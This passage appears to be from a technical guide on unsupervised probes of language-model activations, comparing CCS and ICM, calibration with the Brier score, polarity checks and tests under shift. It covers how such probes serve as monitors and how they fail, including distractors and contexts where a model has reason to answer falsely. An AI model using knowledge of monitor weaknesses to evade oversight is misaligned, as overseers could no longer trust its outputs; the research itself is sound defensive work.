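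| Task | Zero-shot, approximate (%) | CCS (%) | ICM labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) | Reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |

The reference labels are correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and single human judgements for Alpaca. ICM comes within about a point of training on the correct answers and does better than training on the human judgements. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) also reports that labels chosen for coherence matched correct labels on average across six models and four datasets.

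ICM and CCS differ in more than their losses, so the loss alone may not explain ICM's ten- to 28-point lead. CCS fits one direction to the activations of a single layer. ICM labels more than 2,000 examples, using many of them together as context, and fine-tuning then changes the model. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, the difference between fitting a linear probe and training the whole model was about ten points even with correct labels. A difference of that size could account for the whole gap on GSM8K, though probably not on TruthfulQA. A fairer test of the objectives would train a linear probe on ICM's labels and compare it with CCS at the same layer.

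ICM's labels may be better than their accuracy suggests. The researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and prompts with the corrupted labels always did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, which would also explain why ICM has the same weakness as CCS. In a test where the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing pointed the model to that preference. Anthropic adds that the basic method does not work with long inputs, since many examples must fit into one prompt.

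For a monitor, one can combine the two approaches by training a probe with cross-entropy on the model's own labels. The probe would need little compute to run, but it could reproduce any systematic errors in those labels, and in the 2026 stress tests a simpler method related to ICM often followed distractors.

### Calibration

Some uses need probabilities as well as a ranking. The loss should then be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the probe outputs the true probability. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)². If a claim is true with probability q, the expected score is

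q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

If a label is 1 with probability q and the probe outputs p, the slope of the expected Brier score with respect to p is 2(p − q). The expected score is therefore lowest only at p = q, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For q = 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 when the probe outputs 0.6 and 0.33 when it outputs 0.9. Cross-entropy is also proper, but the CCS loss is not.

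In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train probes that estimate whether a language model acting as a judge has picked the better of two replies. They trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts, labelled by whether the judge was right. The probe's output is a weighted sum of a middle layer's activations at the last token, clipped to between 0 and 1.

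Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a probe outputs 0.8 for 100 verdicts and 70 of them are right, the gap is 0.1. The table compares the Brier score with cross-entropy. The first two test sets come from the same collection as the training data.

| Test set | Llama 70B, cross-entropy | Llama 70B, Brier | Qwen 32B, cross-entropy | Qwen 32B, Brier | GPT-OSS 20B, cross-entropy | GPT-OSS 20B, Brier |
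|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 0.164 | 0.037 | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.187 | 0.157 |
| Correctness | 0.150 | 0.037 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| JudgeBench | 0.218 | 0.062 | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.162 | 0.146 |
| RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.148 | 0.096 | 0.191 |

The Brier score gives the lower error in eight of the nine comparisons on the first three test sets, but the higher error in every comparison on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, with judges right on about 86% of its items on average, compared with 63% for human preferences. A probe that learned to give low confidence on hard verdicts is underconfident there, while an overconfident probe can look well calibrated because the judge is usually right. Calibration therefore needs to be rechecked whenever the difficulty of the inputs changes.

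Part of the advantage may also come from the clipping. If the team clipped the cross-entropy probes' logits too, instead of applying a sigmoid, the resulting probabilities would be wrong even after perfect training. A logit of 0.4, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.6, not 0.4.

A probe can have low calibration error and still be unable to pick out mistakes. The Llama 8B judge was right on 55% of JudgeBench, so a constant output of 0.55 would have had no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier-trained probe's AUROC was only 0.52 for this judge, so both measures are necessary.

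Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs correct verdicts for training. Without any labels, it is safer to treat a probe's outputs as a ranking.

### Polarity checks

Some checks need no labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements in opposite ways. Let a+ and a− be the probe's outputs for a statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and let b+ and b− be its outputs for the opposite statement. The two metrics are

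polar consistency = ± [(a+ − b−)² + (a− − b+)²] / 2

contradiction index = a+b+ + a−b−.

Polar consistency is positive if a+ − b+ and b− − a− have the same sign, and negative if they have opposite signs. The last factor of the published formula contains a misprint, so the rule here follows the definitions just above that formula. The first three rows of the table are the paper's examples.

| Behaviour of the probe | a+ | a− | b+ | b− | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
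|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Consistent, with the sign reversed | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Detects only the word "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Polar consistency is close to zero for both a perfectly consistent probe and an undecided one, so it is only informative alongside the contradiction index, which is 0 for a perfectly consistent probe and 0.5 for an undecided one. Sadiekh and colleagues applied the metrics to pairs of harmful and safe statements. Among results for larger models with at least 75% accuracy at separating the two kinds, the median contradiction index was 0.41, closer to the value for an undecided probe than to the ideal.

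A perfect score of zero on both metrics does not show which concept the probe has learned either. A probe that only detects negation, like most of Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes, could get this score by outputting 1 and 0 for a statement's contrast pair and 0 and 1 for the pair made from its negation. Detecting this problem requires testing the probe on labelled statements in which "not" appears about equally often in true and false ones.

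As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The differences between negated and reworded pairs were only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes therefore seem to respond to the meaning of "not" rather than merely to an extra word.

### Testing under shift

The final tests should change one thing at a time. Useful changes include a new topic, negation, a phrase added after the answer, and a context in which the model has a reason to answer falsely. The builder can also plant a random distractor, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion. If the real data will be unbalanced, the training set for this test should be unbalanced too.

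Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe can fail without anyone noticing. If a probe is meant to detect lawbreaking that people would miss, nobody can label realistic test cases, and a failure may become apparent only after serious harm. They recommend evaluation sets that contain the difficulties expected in the most important uses.

When these tests disagree about which objective is better, the worst result should get more weight than the average. A probe with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55 on three tests has a slightly higher average than one that scores 0.80 on all of them, but it is nearly useless if deployment resembles the third test.
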